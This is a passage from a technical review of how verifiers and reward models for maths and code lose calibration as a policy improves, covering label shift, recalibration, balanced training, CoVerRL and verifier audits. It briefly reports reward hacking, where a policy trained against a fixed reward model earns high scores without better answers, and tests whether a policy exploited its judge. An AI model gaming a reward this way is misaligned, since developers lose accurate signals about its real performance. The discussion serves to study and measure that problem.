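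The improvement on AIME was partly easy to achieve because Llama-3.2-1B solves almost nothing there, so a model that always predicted a probability near zero would also be nearly calibrated. For the two most accurate policies on MATH-500, recalibration helped little, and a version of the measure that weights all score bins equally got slightly worse. Some of the original overestimation may also reflect what the score measures. If a process reward model learns to judge whether a step is correct, it should give a correct first step a high score even if the policy goes wrong later.

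Park and colleagues also tried simpler methods that adjust the score without using the text. These worked for weak policies whose scores were consistently too high, but usually failed on AIME when fitted on MATH. The retrained layer did better because it could also use the type of question and the position of the step.

### A judge in reinforcement learning

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration on finished answers while a policy was training, in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 maths problems for 100 steps with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Each step used eight answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 25,600 answers per run. They recorded whether each answer was correct but didn't use this in the reward.

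The reward came from a model with about 26 billion parameters that reads an answer and uses a layer trained for making decisions to output the probability that the answer is correct. The comparison judge (the "softmax judge") used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the model's predictions for the next word. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a slope and a constant for each judge on 1,024 answers by four other models, 36% of them correct, and then froze both.

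| On the policy's own answers | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus actual correct share | −4 to −6 points | −9 to −13 points |

Both judges underestimated the policy's accuracy by a fairly constant amount during training. That is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the policy didn't improve much. With the decision judge, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, an increase of only about 1.3 times in the odds of a correct answer. The shift from the four models' answers to this policy's answers was much larger.

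When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same policy on only the 1,758 problems it usually failed, the gap changed sign. The decision judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The judge's AUC was still 0.89, and it accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps. So the policy did not learn to exploit this judge, at least in a short run with a judge many times the policy's size.

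### How much the base rate explains

Label shift predicts both signs. A judge calibrated on answers that are 36% correct should be too pessimistic about a more accurate policy and too optimistic on problems where only 17% of answers are correct. We can also check whether it predicts the right size. If the scores within each class keep their distribution, then

average score − c_new = −(1 − m) × (c_new − c_old) ÷ (1 − c_old)

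where m is the average score of correct answers. On the calibration answers, the decision judge had an AUC of 0.877. If its log-odds are roughly normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, m is about 0.63.

For the hard problems, the formula gives a gap of +11 points, which matches the measured gap. The fall in the base rate can therefore explain the whole effect there. Multiplying the odds by 0.36, the factor for a fall from 36% to 17%, should have removed most of it.

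The formula fits the full set of problems less well. Before training, the policy failed all eight attempts on 15% of the problems, and 57% of the groups in training were either all correct or all wrong. If the mixed groups were half correct on average, c was about 64%, and the formula predicts a gap of −16 points, about three times the measured one. Something else must have raised the scores of correct answers or lowered those of wrong ones, and the AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.956. Such a change also breaks the label-shift assumption, but in a direction that helps the judge. These are rough calculations from one training run on each set of problems, so the exact match on the hard problems may be partly luck.

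The formula also suggests why the softmax judge undervalued answers more. A judge that separates correct from wrong answers less well has a lower m, so the same rise in c produces a larger gap. The two judges' calibration errors were fairly close on the answers used for fitting, at 0.048 and 0.062. Much of the later difference may therefore come from how informative the scores are rather than how well the researchers calibrated them.

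### Does a fixed process reward model get worse?

Gupta and Joshi say that a process reward model trained in advance loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, citing *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Cui and colleagues argue that a policy trained against a fixed reward model eventually earns high scores without giving better answers (reward hacking), because its outputs drift away from those the reward model learned from. They grade each new batch of outputs against an answer key and use the grades to train both the reward model and the policy. They report that updating the reward model in this way was key to the method's success.

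Training rewards a policy for errors that its reward model accepts, so the reward model could plausibly become worse at judging the policy's answers. But a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that this has happened. A verifier with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90 has an accuracy of 87% at c = 30% and 81% at c = 90%, even though its TPR and TNR are unchanged. Separating the two effects requires measuring TPR and TNR at several points in training. An improvement after updating the reward model doesn't separate them, because training on new outputs adjusts it to both the new share of correct answers and the new errors.

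### Repairs and the labels they need

The simplest correction adds one constant to the log-odds of every score. If the policy's accuracy, c, rises from 30% to 90%, the constant is the natural logarithm of 21, or about 3.04. The correction requires no labels if the developer can estimate c from the verifier's outputs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove an upper bound on the error of this repair for binned scores. Its main term is the calibration error under the old policy times 2κ, where κ is the largest importance weight divided by the smallest. Here the weights are 3 and 1/7, so κ is 21 and the main term is 42 times the old error. A second term covers errors in the estimated weights. This is a worst-case bound, but it guarantees little after a large shift unless the old scores were very well calibrated.

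It therefore makes sense to use the plentiful old labels to fix the old scores first. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyses a two-stage method that does this. The first stage sorts old outputs by score into equal-sized bins and replaces each score with the share of outputs in its bin that are correct. The second stage applies the odds correction, using a small labelled sample from the new distribution only to count correct and incorrect outputs.

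In the simulation, the positive class falls from 50% to 10% of examples, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the corrected score and the true probability of a positive given the original score.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Bins from the old labels only | 0.019 |
| Bins from the new labels only | 0.051 |
| Odds correction only | 0.026 |
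| Both stages | 0.0034 |

The bins from the new labels were fairly well calibrated, but so few bins lost most of the information in the scores. The simulation satisfied the label shift assumption by design, so it shows how to use scarce labels when that assumption holds.

With about 100 labelled outputs from the new policy, a developer can instead refit both a slope and a constant. The slope matters when errors become harder to detect across the whole range of scores. If the log-odds are normally distributed with equal spread and the wrong outputs move halfway towards the correct ones, the right slope is exactly 0.5. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this method on programming answers, where the fit from maths left a calibration error of 0.142. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced the error to 0.090. On graduate-level science questions, refitting reduced it from 0.088 to 0.075. They propose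 the same method for the hard maths problems but haven't tested it there.

Refitting the whole curve requires no assumption about its shape but needs the most labels. Sun and colleagues show that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of labels. Reducing the squared error to a tenth of its value takes about 32 times as many labels from the new policy when refitting from scratch, and ten times as many with the two-stage method, provided there are enough old labels. Fitting only a slope and a constant is similarly efficient if the true curve has that shape. Otherwise, some error remains no matter how many labels are used.

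Guarantees for individual bins require even more labelled outputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound requires about 1,340 in each bin to ensure, with 95% confidence, that all ten bins are accurate to within 5 percentage points. Useful improvements often need far fewer, as the programming result shows, but without that guarantee.

### Where the constant shift fails

The constant shift turns a score of 0.5 at c = 30% into 0.955 at c = 90%. If wrong outputs now receive this score three times as often, while correct ones receive it as often as before, the odds are 7 instead of 21, and the true probability is 0.875.

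The difference between the corrected score and the true probability can determine whether an answer is worth giving. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a correct answer and −20 for an error, answering has a positive expected payoff only when the probability of being correct is above 0.952. The corrected score of 0.955 is just above this threshold, but at the true probability of 0.875, each answer loses 1.6 on average.

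The odds correction has a larger error in Agnihotri and Kapoor's data, though there the shift comes from a change of task, not from training. Of the maths answers with uncalibrated judge scores above 0.9, 87% were correct. Overall, 36% of maths answers and 60% of programs were correct, so the odds correction predicts that 95% of programs scoring above 0.9 are correct, but only 74% were. From the published counts, about 2.5% of wrong maths answers scored above 0.9, compared with 31% of wrong programs. Agnihotri and Kapoor's explanation is that a judge that only reads a program can't detect every edge case that makes it fail a hidden test.

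A new slope isn't always enough either. In the earlier example, the policy has c = 90%, nine tenths of its errors have the same score distribution as correct outputs, and the rest score like the old errors.

| Score under the old policy (c = 30%) | After the constant shift | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.175 | 0.636 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.840 |
| 0.50 | 0.955 | 0.905 |
| 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.908 |
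| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.909 |

The shifted scores are too high at the top and much too low at the bottom. Even the highest-scoring outputs are wrong 9% of the time, because convincing errors occur at every score that correct outputs receive. A low score is weaker evidence of an error than before, since few of the remaining errors receive one. The true calibration curve is steep at low scores and almost flat at high scores, so a single slope can't fit it. Refitting the whole curve would make the scores calibrated, but it couldn't help the verifier distinguish convincing errors from correct outputs.

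With a labelled sample, the developer can test whether label shift holds by calculating the constant from the change in c and also fitting it directly to the labelled outputs. Under label shift, the two values should agree apart from sampling error. If the fitted constant is clearly lower, the wrong outputs probably score higher than they used to. Agreement is weaker evidence for label shift than disagreement is against it, because errors at different scores can cancel out.

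### What recalibration changes

Like the odds correction, applying the same positive slope to every output doesn't change their order, so best-of-N selection and the AUC stay the same. Binning can create ties, and a method that takes the text as input, such as the layer Park and colleagues retrained, can change the order. Park and colleagues used the recalibrated scores to decide how many answers to sample and the original scores to choose among them.

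Recalibration can change any decision that depends on the size of a score. Unless the developer also moves the threshold for acceptance or abstention, different outputs will pass it. The winner of a score-weighted vote can also change. Suppose three samples agree on one answer with scores of 0.3 each, and a fourth gives another answer with a score of 0.95. The fourth sample's answer wins by 0.95 to 0.90. After recalibration for the shift from c = 30% to 90%, the answer shared by the three samples wins by 2.7 to about 1.

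The number of attempts also depends on the score. To get at least one correct answer with probability C, Park and colleagues calculate that a policy with success probability p needs about

log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p)

independent attempts. For C = 99%, that is 13 attempts at p = 0.3 but only two at p = 0.9, so a score left over from a weaker policy wastes computation. Scores that are too high do the opposite. With the original process reward model, this rule allowed Llama-3.2-1B about one attempt per MATH-500 question, and accuracy was 22.8%. With recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the full budget of 64 attempts and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from using all of it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the recalibrated scores saved 77% of the attempts at a cost of 1.7 points of accuracy.

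Recalibration can matter in reinforcement learning even when it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Agnihotri and Kapoor subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so differences between scores determine how strongly the policy changes. Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 differ by 0.2, but recalibrating them for the shift to c = 90% gives 0.955 and 0.9, which differ by only 0.055. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which would remove much of this effect.

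### One correct share for many questions

Using a single c assumes that the odds of a correct answer rose by the same factor on every question. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, accuracy rose from 60% to 98% on the easy ones and from 20% to 50% on the hard ones, so the odds rose by a factor of 33 on easy questions and 4 on hard ones. Overall accuracy rose from 40% to 74%, which gives a factor of 4.3. If a score of 0.5 was calibrated within each group, it should become 0.97 on easy questions and 0.80 on hard ones. The overall correction gives 0.81 for both, which is far too low for the easy questions.

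Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge probably made mistakes of this kind in both directions during the full run. Hard problems were 31% of the full set. If the judge overrated the answers to them by 11 points there too, the overall gap of −5 points means that it underrated the answers to the other problems by about 12. Adding a constant to every score to bring the average gap to zero would have made the judge overrate the answers to the hard problems even more.

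Estimating c for each question separately is rarely practical. With eight answers to a question and c near 50%, an estimate based on the acceptance rate of the verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±50 points. Estimating c for groups of similar questions is more realistic. Correcting each group separately doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects, because all answers to one question get the same shift. It does change the order of answers to different questions, and so which ones a developer would send to a human reviewer first.

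Sometimes the groups need different curves as well as different constants. Verifiers reject correct answers far more often on hard questions, so a rejection there is much weaker evidence of an error. Fitting a slope and a constant for each of four groups, at 100 labels per group, would take 400 labels for every new version of the policy.

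## Training a verifier when wrong outputs become rare

A verifier needs more training to catch the convincing errors that recalibration can't expose. That training requires wrong outputs, which an accurate policy rarely produces. When the policy's accuracy c is 97%, 10,000 sampled outputs contain about 300 errors.

Rare errors also change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a verifier earns a point for each correct verdict on those 10,000 outputs. The example verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, is right 89.7% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 97% of the time. Training on this mix therefore pushes a useful verifier towards accepting everything. Rejecting an output scores better on average than accepting it only if the output is more likely wrong than right, which requires evidence strong enough to overcome prior odds of 32 to 1 that it is right.

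A verifier that outputs scores has less of this problem because it can lower a score from 0.97 to 0.90 without rejecting anything, but it still has only 300 errors to train on.

### Equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs

The usual remedy is to balance the training data. From the 10,000 outputs, a developer can keep the 300 errors and a random 300 of the 9,700 correct outputs, or keep all the outputs and repeat each error about 32 times. On the balanced data, a verifier that accepts every output is right only half the time, while the example verifier is right 85% of the time.

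Balancing leaves the scores calibrated for c = 50%. For a policy with c = 97%, the odds correction therefore adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.03) ≈ 3.48 to every score's log-odds. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.97, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.78. In principle, this fully restores calibration if the developer selected examples by label alone.

Many training sets don't meet that condition, because the developer balances each question separately. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per problem and kept at most 16 correct and 16 wrong ones. A problem with 45 correct and 5 wrong solutions contributes 16 and 5, so its odds of a correct solution fall from 9 to 3.2. A problem with 5 correct and 45 wrong contributes 5 and 16, so its odds rise from 0.11 to 0.31. No single constant restores both problems' original odds, because the first needs a factor of 2.8 and the second a factor of 0.36.

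Balancing by question still has the advantage that the verifier can't do well just by recognising easy questions, so it has to examine the solution. The missing constants don't affect best-of-N selection, but a developer who wants to use the scores as probabilities across questions has to recalibrate them after training.

This kind of balance requires more samples as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 97% of the time, 50 samples contain one or two wrong solutions, and finding 16 takes about 530 samples. The extra samples are useful. Zhang and colleagues found that their reasoning verifier kept improving when they raised the number of training solutions per problem from 8 to 32.

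### One model as policy and verifier

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used balanced training while the policy was improving. It trained a single model to solve maths problems and judge its own solutions, without reference answers.

Their starting point was test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. The weakness of this method is that the model becomes more and more confident in its most common mistakes. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, the share of rewards that were right fell from about 95% to 80%, and the majority answer stayed right for only about 70% of questions. (Rewards can be more accurate than labels because an answer that differs from a wrong majority answer is usually wrong too, so it deserves no reward.)

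CoVerRL adds a verifier to this loop:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model judges up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. The question stays in the training batch only if more than half of the verdicts are positive.
3. The model judges a solution with the least common answer, as many times as it gave verdicts in step 2.
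4. After each negative verdict, the model writes six revised solutions.
5. A GRPO update rewards solutions that match the majority answer. It also rewards verdicts that accept the majority answer or reject the least common one.

Step 3 requires equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. The eight positive verdicts may cover eight different solutions, but the eight negative ones come from the model judging a single solution eight times. The errors are therefore much less varied than an even split suggests.

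The labels are also noisy. On average, 95% of verification rewards were correct for Llama-3.2-3B, but only 87% were for Qwen2.5-7B. The least common answer is nearly always wrong, so most of the bad labels are probably on wrong solutions marked correct. If all of them are, about a quarter of the solutions that Qwen2.5-7B learned to accept were wrong, and these were the mistakes it made most consistently.

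Pan and colleagues argue that GRPO focuses balanced training on the verifier's weaknesses. They show that the training signal from repeated verdicts on one answer is proportional to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the verifier accepts the answer. If the verifier accepts a correct answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, the signal from the wrong answer is 2.3 times as strong.

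However, the same formula gives too little weight to the most convincing errors. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer 99% of the time, that answer has less than half the influence of the correct one. All eight verdicts will be positive 92% of the time, and the verifier then learns nothing from them because GRPO only compares verdicts within the group.

### The run that rejected everything

To test the balancing rule, Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B without balancing, using majority-vote labels and PAG, an earlier method in which a model checks and revises its own answers. The verifier came to reject nearly every answer, with a TPR near zero and a TNR near 100%. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and accuracy on first attempts then collapsed too.

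Pan and colleagues blame the unbalanced data. They think the model overfitted to the features of wrong solutions, because wrong solutions vary while those with the majority answer tend to resemble one another. But the run also used PPO instead of GRPO and normalised the rewards differently, so it doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

The verifier's collapse into rejecting everything is also weak evidence about what happens when errors are rare. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B solved only 43% of the problems in MATH-500, so a verifier that rejected all its solutions would have been right more often than not. This base rate may have contributed to the collapse, but with a policy at c = 97%, the base rate should push a verifier towards accepting everything.

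### How much of the improvement is the base rate

With balancing, the TNR for Qwen3-1.7B rose during training from about 22% to nearly 50%. The share of correct solutions that the verifier discarded, which the paper calls the "false positive rate", stayed around 5%, so the TPR was about 95%. Zhou and colleagues had found that the TNR of untrained verifiers falls as generators get stronger. Here the TNR rose as the generator got stronger, because the verifier was training on the generator's current outputs.

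The filter in step 2 multiplies the odds that a majority answer is right by TPR ÷ FPR. Over the run, this ratio rose from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the share of labels that were right rose from 75% to 88%. If the TPR and FPR apply to whole questions, at the start of the run about 71% of majority answers were right before filtering, and at the end about 79% were. The original filter would have raised that 79% to about 82%, so the better verifier directly explains five or six of the 13 points. The rest comes from a more accurate policy, which the better labels had helped to train.

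The paper's headline figures need a similar adjustment. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a verifier rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, while its accuracy on first attempts rose from 50.1% to 76.8%. The evaluation procedure implies that the verifier judged the model's own first attempts. If so, a verifier that accepted every answer would have gained 26.7 points simply because more answers were correct. The trained verifier gained 32.5 points, which increased its lead over accepting everything from 3.9 points to 9.7.

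Even so, these figures are compatible with a large rise in TNR. Verification accuracy equals c × TPR + (1 − c) × TNR, so if TPR had been 95% throughout, TNR on MATH-500 would have risen from 13% to 58%. Without assuming any TPR, we can calculate the lowest and highest TNR that fit the published figures.

| Qwen2.5-7B | First attempts correct | Verdicts correct | Possible TNR before | Possible TNR after |
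|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.1% → 76.8% | 54.0% → 86.5% | 8–100% | 42–100% |
| AMC | 25.5% → 47.6% | 30.9% → 70.9% | 7–41% | 44–100% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2% → 14.6% | 12.9% → 58.8% | 8–14% | 52–69% |
| GPQA | 29.9% → 36.2% | 35.7% → 58.4% | 8–51% | 35–92% |

The clearest evidence comes from AIME, where most attempts are wrong both before and after training. The TNR there must have risen from at most 14% to at least 52%, although AIME has only 30 problems. Verification accuracy alone would make the same verifier look poor, because rejecting every AIME solution would have been right 85.4% of the time. The possible TNR ranges before and after training overlap on MATH-500, which has the most impressive headline figure, so the TNR may not have risen there.

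Testing a verifier on a fixed set of solutions avoids the problem, because a better policy can't change the share of them that are correct. On the maths part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, CoVerRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.7 to 60.9 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 58.6 to 70.0. These gains are smaller than CoVerRL's headline gains.

Training the verifier also helped the policy. When Pan and colleagues left verification out of the training, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.6% instead of 69.0%, and revising rejected answers no longer raised accuracy.

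### Importance weights and the cost of mistakes

A developer with many old labelled outputs can reweight them instead of collecting new ones. When c rises from 30% to 90%, the label-shift weights are again 3 for correct outputs and 1/7 (about 0.14) for wrong ones.

Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, is

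(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 old outputs, this is 1,000² ÷ 2,714, or 368. Nearly all of the remaining information comes from the 300 correct outputs, and the 700 wrong ones together count as 100.

These weights are right for a verifier whose scores should be calibrated for the new policy. But they reduce the influence of wrong outputs on training, and a developer who wants to catch those outputs needs to increase it. The weights account for how common each kind of output is but not for how much harm a mistake does.

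Cost weighting multiplies each label-shift weight by the loss from misjudging that kind of output. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a correct answer and −20 for an error, rejecting a correct answer loses 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 20. The weights become 3 for correct outputs and 2.86 for wrong ones.

| Weighting of 1,000 old outputs (c = 30%) | Weight, correct | Weight, wrong | Errors' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
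|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 70% | 1,000 |
| Balanced | 1.67 | 0.71 | 50% | 840 |
| Label shift to c = 90% | 3 | 0.14 | 10% | 368 |
| Label shift and cost | 3 | 2.86 | 69% | 1,000 |

With these payoffs, the old data have almost the right mix of correct and wrong outputs, and the developer could leave them unweighted. The close match is a coincidence of these numbers, but when accepting an error does a lot of harm, the right training set can contain many more errors than the policy now makes.

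Cost weighting also shifts the verifier's scores. Here it reduces the verifier's odds that an output is correct to one-twentieth of their true value, and adding ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to the log-odds corrects this. For an ideal verifier, training with cost weights and accepting above 0.5 is equivalent to training without them and accepting above 0.952. The choice matters for real verifiers, which can't fit every kind of output equally well, and for verifiers that give only a verdict, which have no threshold to adjust.

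### Large networks may ignore the weights

Weighting may also have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 on several architectures and tasks. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

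Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical explanation for this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The effect of the weights fades once the network can separate the training examples perfectly, because there are then no mistakes left to trade off against each other.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout did not. They point out that the influence of the importance weights then depends on how strongly the developer regularises. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation also restores part of the effect.

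Whether weighting errors more heavily helps a verifier probably depends on how long it trains. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass over the data, and weights should still matter after so little training. A verifier that sees the same 300 errors many times may memorise them, and then neither weighting the errors nor repeating them to balance the data should help. Dropping correct outputs is different because it changes which examples the network has to fit. These are inferences from other classifiers, so a developer would need to test them by training with and without the weights and comparing TPR and TNR on new outputs.

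### Finding errors worth learning from

The verifier already catches many of the errors in a balanced set. Of the 300 errors at c = 97%, the example verifier rejects 240, so it gets only 60 wrong.

OpenAI's researchers had already searched for such errors when building PRM800K, a 2023 dataset of solutions with human grades for each step. They looked for wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. V-STaR, a method from 2024, instead trains a verifier on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. Pairing balances the labels but doesn't make the errors harder. Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers trained this way did worse than their own.

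A developer can find convincing errors automatically if reference answers are available, but otherwise someone has to check accepted outputs by hand. The example verifier accepts 8,730 correct outputs and 60 wrong ones, so finding one convincing error takes almost 150 checks on average. Selecting errors by their scores also changes the distribution of wrong outputs in the training set. Adding a constant afterwards then no longer restores calibration, and the developer has to recalibrate on randomly chosen outputs.

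Unlike PRM800K, which favored convincing wrong answers, CoVerRL uses the least common answer as its wrong example, and this is often an odd slip that few readers would find convincing. The choice seems to have mattered little. When Pan and colleagues picked a wrong answer at random instead, accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500 and was slightly lower on AIME and GPQA. The verifier also learned to catch some common errors. After 100 steps, it rejected about 40% of the wrong answers that more than a fifth of the samples agreed on.

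Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, use the most common wrong answers. Their method also trains one model in both roles without reference answers, but it uses the verifier differently depending on how many of the 64 sampled answers agree:

- If at least 60% agree, the majority answer is the label, and the verifier practises on the three most common answers.
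- If between 40% and 60% agree, the majority answer is the label and the verifier does nothing.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier judges the five most common answers eight times each. Of those that pass more than half of their checks, the most common becomes the label. If none passes, the method skips the question.

When 60% or more of the 64 samples agree, the verifier trains on up to two wrong answers for each one labelled correct, even if the policy is nearly always right. If all 64 give the same answer, the question provides no wrong answers to train on. The verifier also receives only the final answer, which it substitutes back into the problem, so it doesn't learn to find mistakes in the reasoning.

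Another way to get more errors is to use harder problems. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained verifiers only on problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, including many it never solved. This supplies plenty of wrong solutions, but a verifier that rejects every solution would be right more than 80% of the time.

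Rewarding the verifier for correct verdicts helped only slightly. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because a label for the final answer doesn't show where a plausible solution goes wrong. They therefore gave a copy of the verifier the reference solution, which makes the flaw much easier to find, and trained the original verifier, without access to the reference, to imitate the copy's verdicts and explanations.

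In tests, the policy revised its solution after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. On the problems it sometimes solved, its final accuracy was 27.4% with the new verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. At the same acceptance rate, the new verifier's acceptance precision was three to five times higher. The method makes more use of each error, so it should suit a policy that makes few of them. But a verifier trained only on hard problems may miss the policy's occasional mistakes on easy ones. Also, as the policy improves, fewer problems remain hard enough to train on.

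### Penalties for accepting errors

When a developer trains a verifier by reinforcement learning, the reward can penalize some mistakes more than others. Li and colleagues give +1 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for rejecting a correct answer and −0.8 for accepting a wrong one. They found that equal penalties led to more false acceptances. With unequal penalties, the "false positive ratio" fell to around 0.6. They don't define this ratio, but if it is the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the verifier was still lenient.

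The penalties affect the decision less than they appear to. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, accepting earns 1.8p − 0.8 on average and rejecting earns 1 − 1.3p. Accepting is better when p is above 0.58, compared with 0.5 for equal penalties. The penalty for accepting a wrong answer would have to be −25 to raise that threshold to 0.952, the threshold for the payoffs of 1 and −20.

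These penalties also do not solve the problem of rare errors. On unbalanced data at c = 97%, a verifier that accepts everything would average 0.946 per verdict, while the example verifier would average only 0.863. The penalties work only if the training set has enough wrong answers. Li and colleagues' training set does, because they choose several candidates per question.

Normalisation can cancel the difference between the penalties. If a GRPO group contains only verdicts on one wrong answer, the rewards are +1 and −0.8. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives the same values as if the rewards had been +1 and −0.3. Li and colleagues normalise by prompt, so the different penalties can have their intended effect only if a prompt's group includes verdicts on both correct and wrong answers.

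### Learning from wrong verdicts

A verifier can also learn from its own mistakes. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied this with verifiers for computer programs. Each training example was a programming problem with two to five candidate programs, and the verifier had to pick the only one that passed all the tests. This format avoids the base-rate problem because the verifier can't accept every program.

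They compared GRPO, which learns from right and wrong verdicts, with RAFT, which samples verdicts and imitates only the right ones. The "negative samples" here are wrong verdicts rather than wrong programs, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when wrong programs are scarce. Verifiers trained with GRPO picked the right program about 12.6 percentage points more often than those trained with RAFT, whether they had 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters. With RAFT, the larger verifiers stopped improving and sometimes got worse during training.

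Training a verifier to imitate only right verdicts would be particularly risky with an accurate policy, because most of the training examples would be acceptances. At c = 97%, the example verifier gives 8,970 right verdicts on 10,000 outputs, and 97% of them are acceptances. Balancing correct and wrong solutions, as Zhang and colleagues did, limits this effect.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested the verifiers on programs by stronger models and on wrong programs that were nearly right. All the training programs came from models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong ones passed fewer than half of their tests. The best verifier picked the right program 88.0% of the time on new problems of the same kind, and 83.7% of the time when the programs came from models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

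This looks more encouraging than Zhou and colleagues' results, but the researchers had again chosen wrong programs that failed more than half of their tests. The stronger models' errors were therefore about as obvious as the old ones. When the weaker models' wrong programs passed 70–90% of the tests, the figure dropped to 66.8%. Learning from wrong verdicts gave little advantage in ranking these nearly correct programs, though it helped a great deal with more obvious errors.

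## Auditing and retraining a verifier on an improved policy's outputs

After a policy improves, a developer can audit the verifier by labelling a sample of the policy's current outputs, and then train the verifier further on such outputs. Both steps need wrong outputs, which are now scarce. If the further training uses only current outputs, the verifier may also lose its ability to recognise mistakes that the policy has stopped making.

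### The price of a hundred errors

An auditor who labels random outputs needs to label about 333 of them to find 100 errors when the policy's accuracy c is 70%, and about 10,000 when c is 99%. If the auditor needs 100 examples of a particular kind of error, and one error in twenty is of that kind, finding them at c = 99% takes about 200,000 labels.

Sampling by verifier score needs fewer labels. The verifier scores every output, which requires no labels, and the auditor then labels a larger fraction of the low-scoring outputs than of the high-scoring ones. To keep the results representative, the auditor weights each labelled output by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the auditor labels half of the outputs that score below 0.5 and a twentieth of the rest, each error found in the low-scoring group counts as 2 errors and each error found in the high-scoring group counts as 20.

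At c = 99%, the example verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 rejects 990 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones out of 10,000. About one rejected output in 13 is wrong, so an auditor who labels only rejected outputs needs about 1,340 labels to find 100 errors.

But the verifier catches all of those errors. To measure the TNR, the auditor also has to estimate how many wrong outputs the verifier accepts, and only 20 of its 8,930 acceptances are wrong. With verdicts alone, the best split of labels between accepted and rejected outputs needs only about 3% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. The verifier's scores can help more. If 15 of the 20 accepted errors are among the 1,500 lowest-scoring accepted outputs, the best split needs about a third fewer labels. The design is least useful for the most convincing errors, because if the accepted errors score just like correct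 outputs, using the scores doesn't reduce the number of labels beyond the 3%.

### What a fall in AUC means

The AUC is useful in an audit because it compares one correct output with one wrong output, however common each kind is. Label shift alone therefore can't lower it. If the AUC falls, either wrong outputs now score higher, correct ones score lower, or the developer has changed the verifier.

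The auditor needs enough wrong outputs to tell whether the AUC has really fallen. For a true AUC of 0.90, ten wrong outputs give a margin of error of roughly ±0.06, however many correct outputs the sample contains. A hundred wrong outputs reduce it to roughly ±0.02.

A verifier's AUC can stay steady while the mix of errors changes, because the change lowers the AUC only if the new errors are harder for the verifier to detect. Cieślak and Łubiński had language models design small rocket engines, and a learned verifier judged whether each design was feasible (printable and able to fit into a given space). During training, designs that were printable but too long rose from 5–8% of the infeasible designs to between 21% and 93%, depending on the run. The AUC for feasibility stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 because the verifier recognised the oversized designs almost as well as the unprintable ones.

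### A checker for one of two conditions

Some systems split a task into conditions and use a separate verifier for each. Cieślak and Łubiński studied a case where success requires two conditions, F and M, but a developer audits a verifier that judges only F against overall success. In their GSM8K experiment, F means the final answer is in the requested box and M means the number is right. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

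| GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the requested box (F) | 42% | 98% |
| Right number (M) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Both (success) | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Share of failures that satisfy F (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of a perfect format checker | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| AUC of the learned format checker | 0.919 | 0.506 |

Success more than doubled, almost entirely because the policy learned the format. The AUCs of the learned checker and of a perfect checker, which just tests for the box, both fell to about chance.

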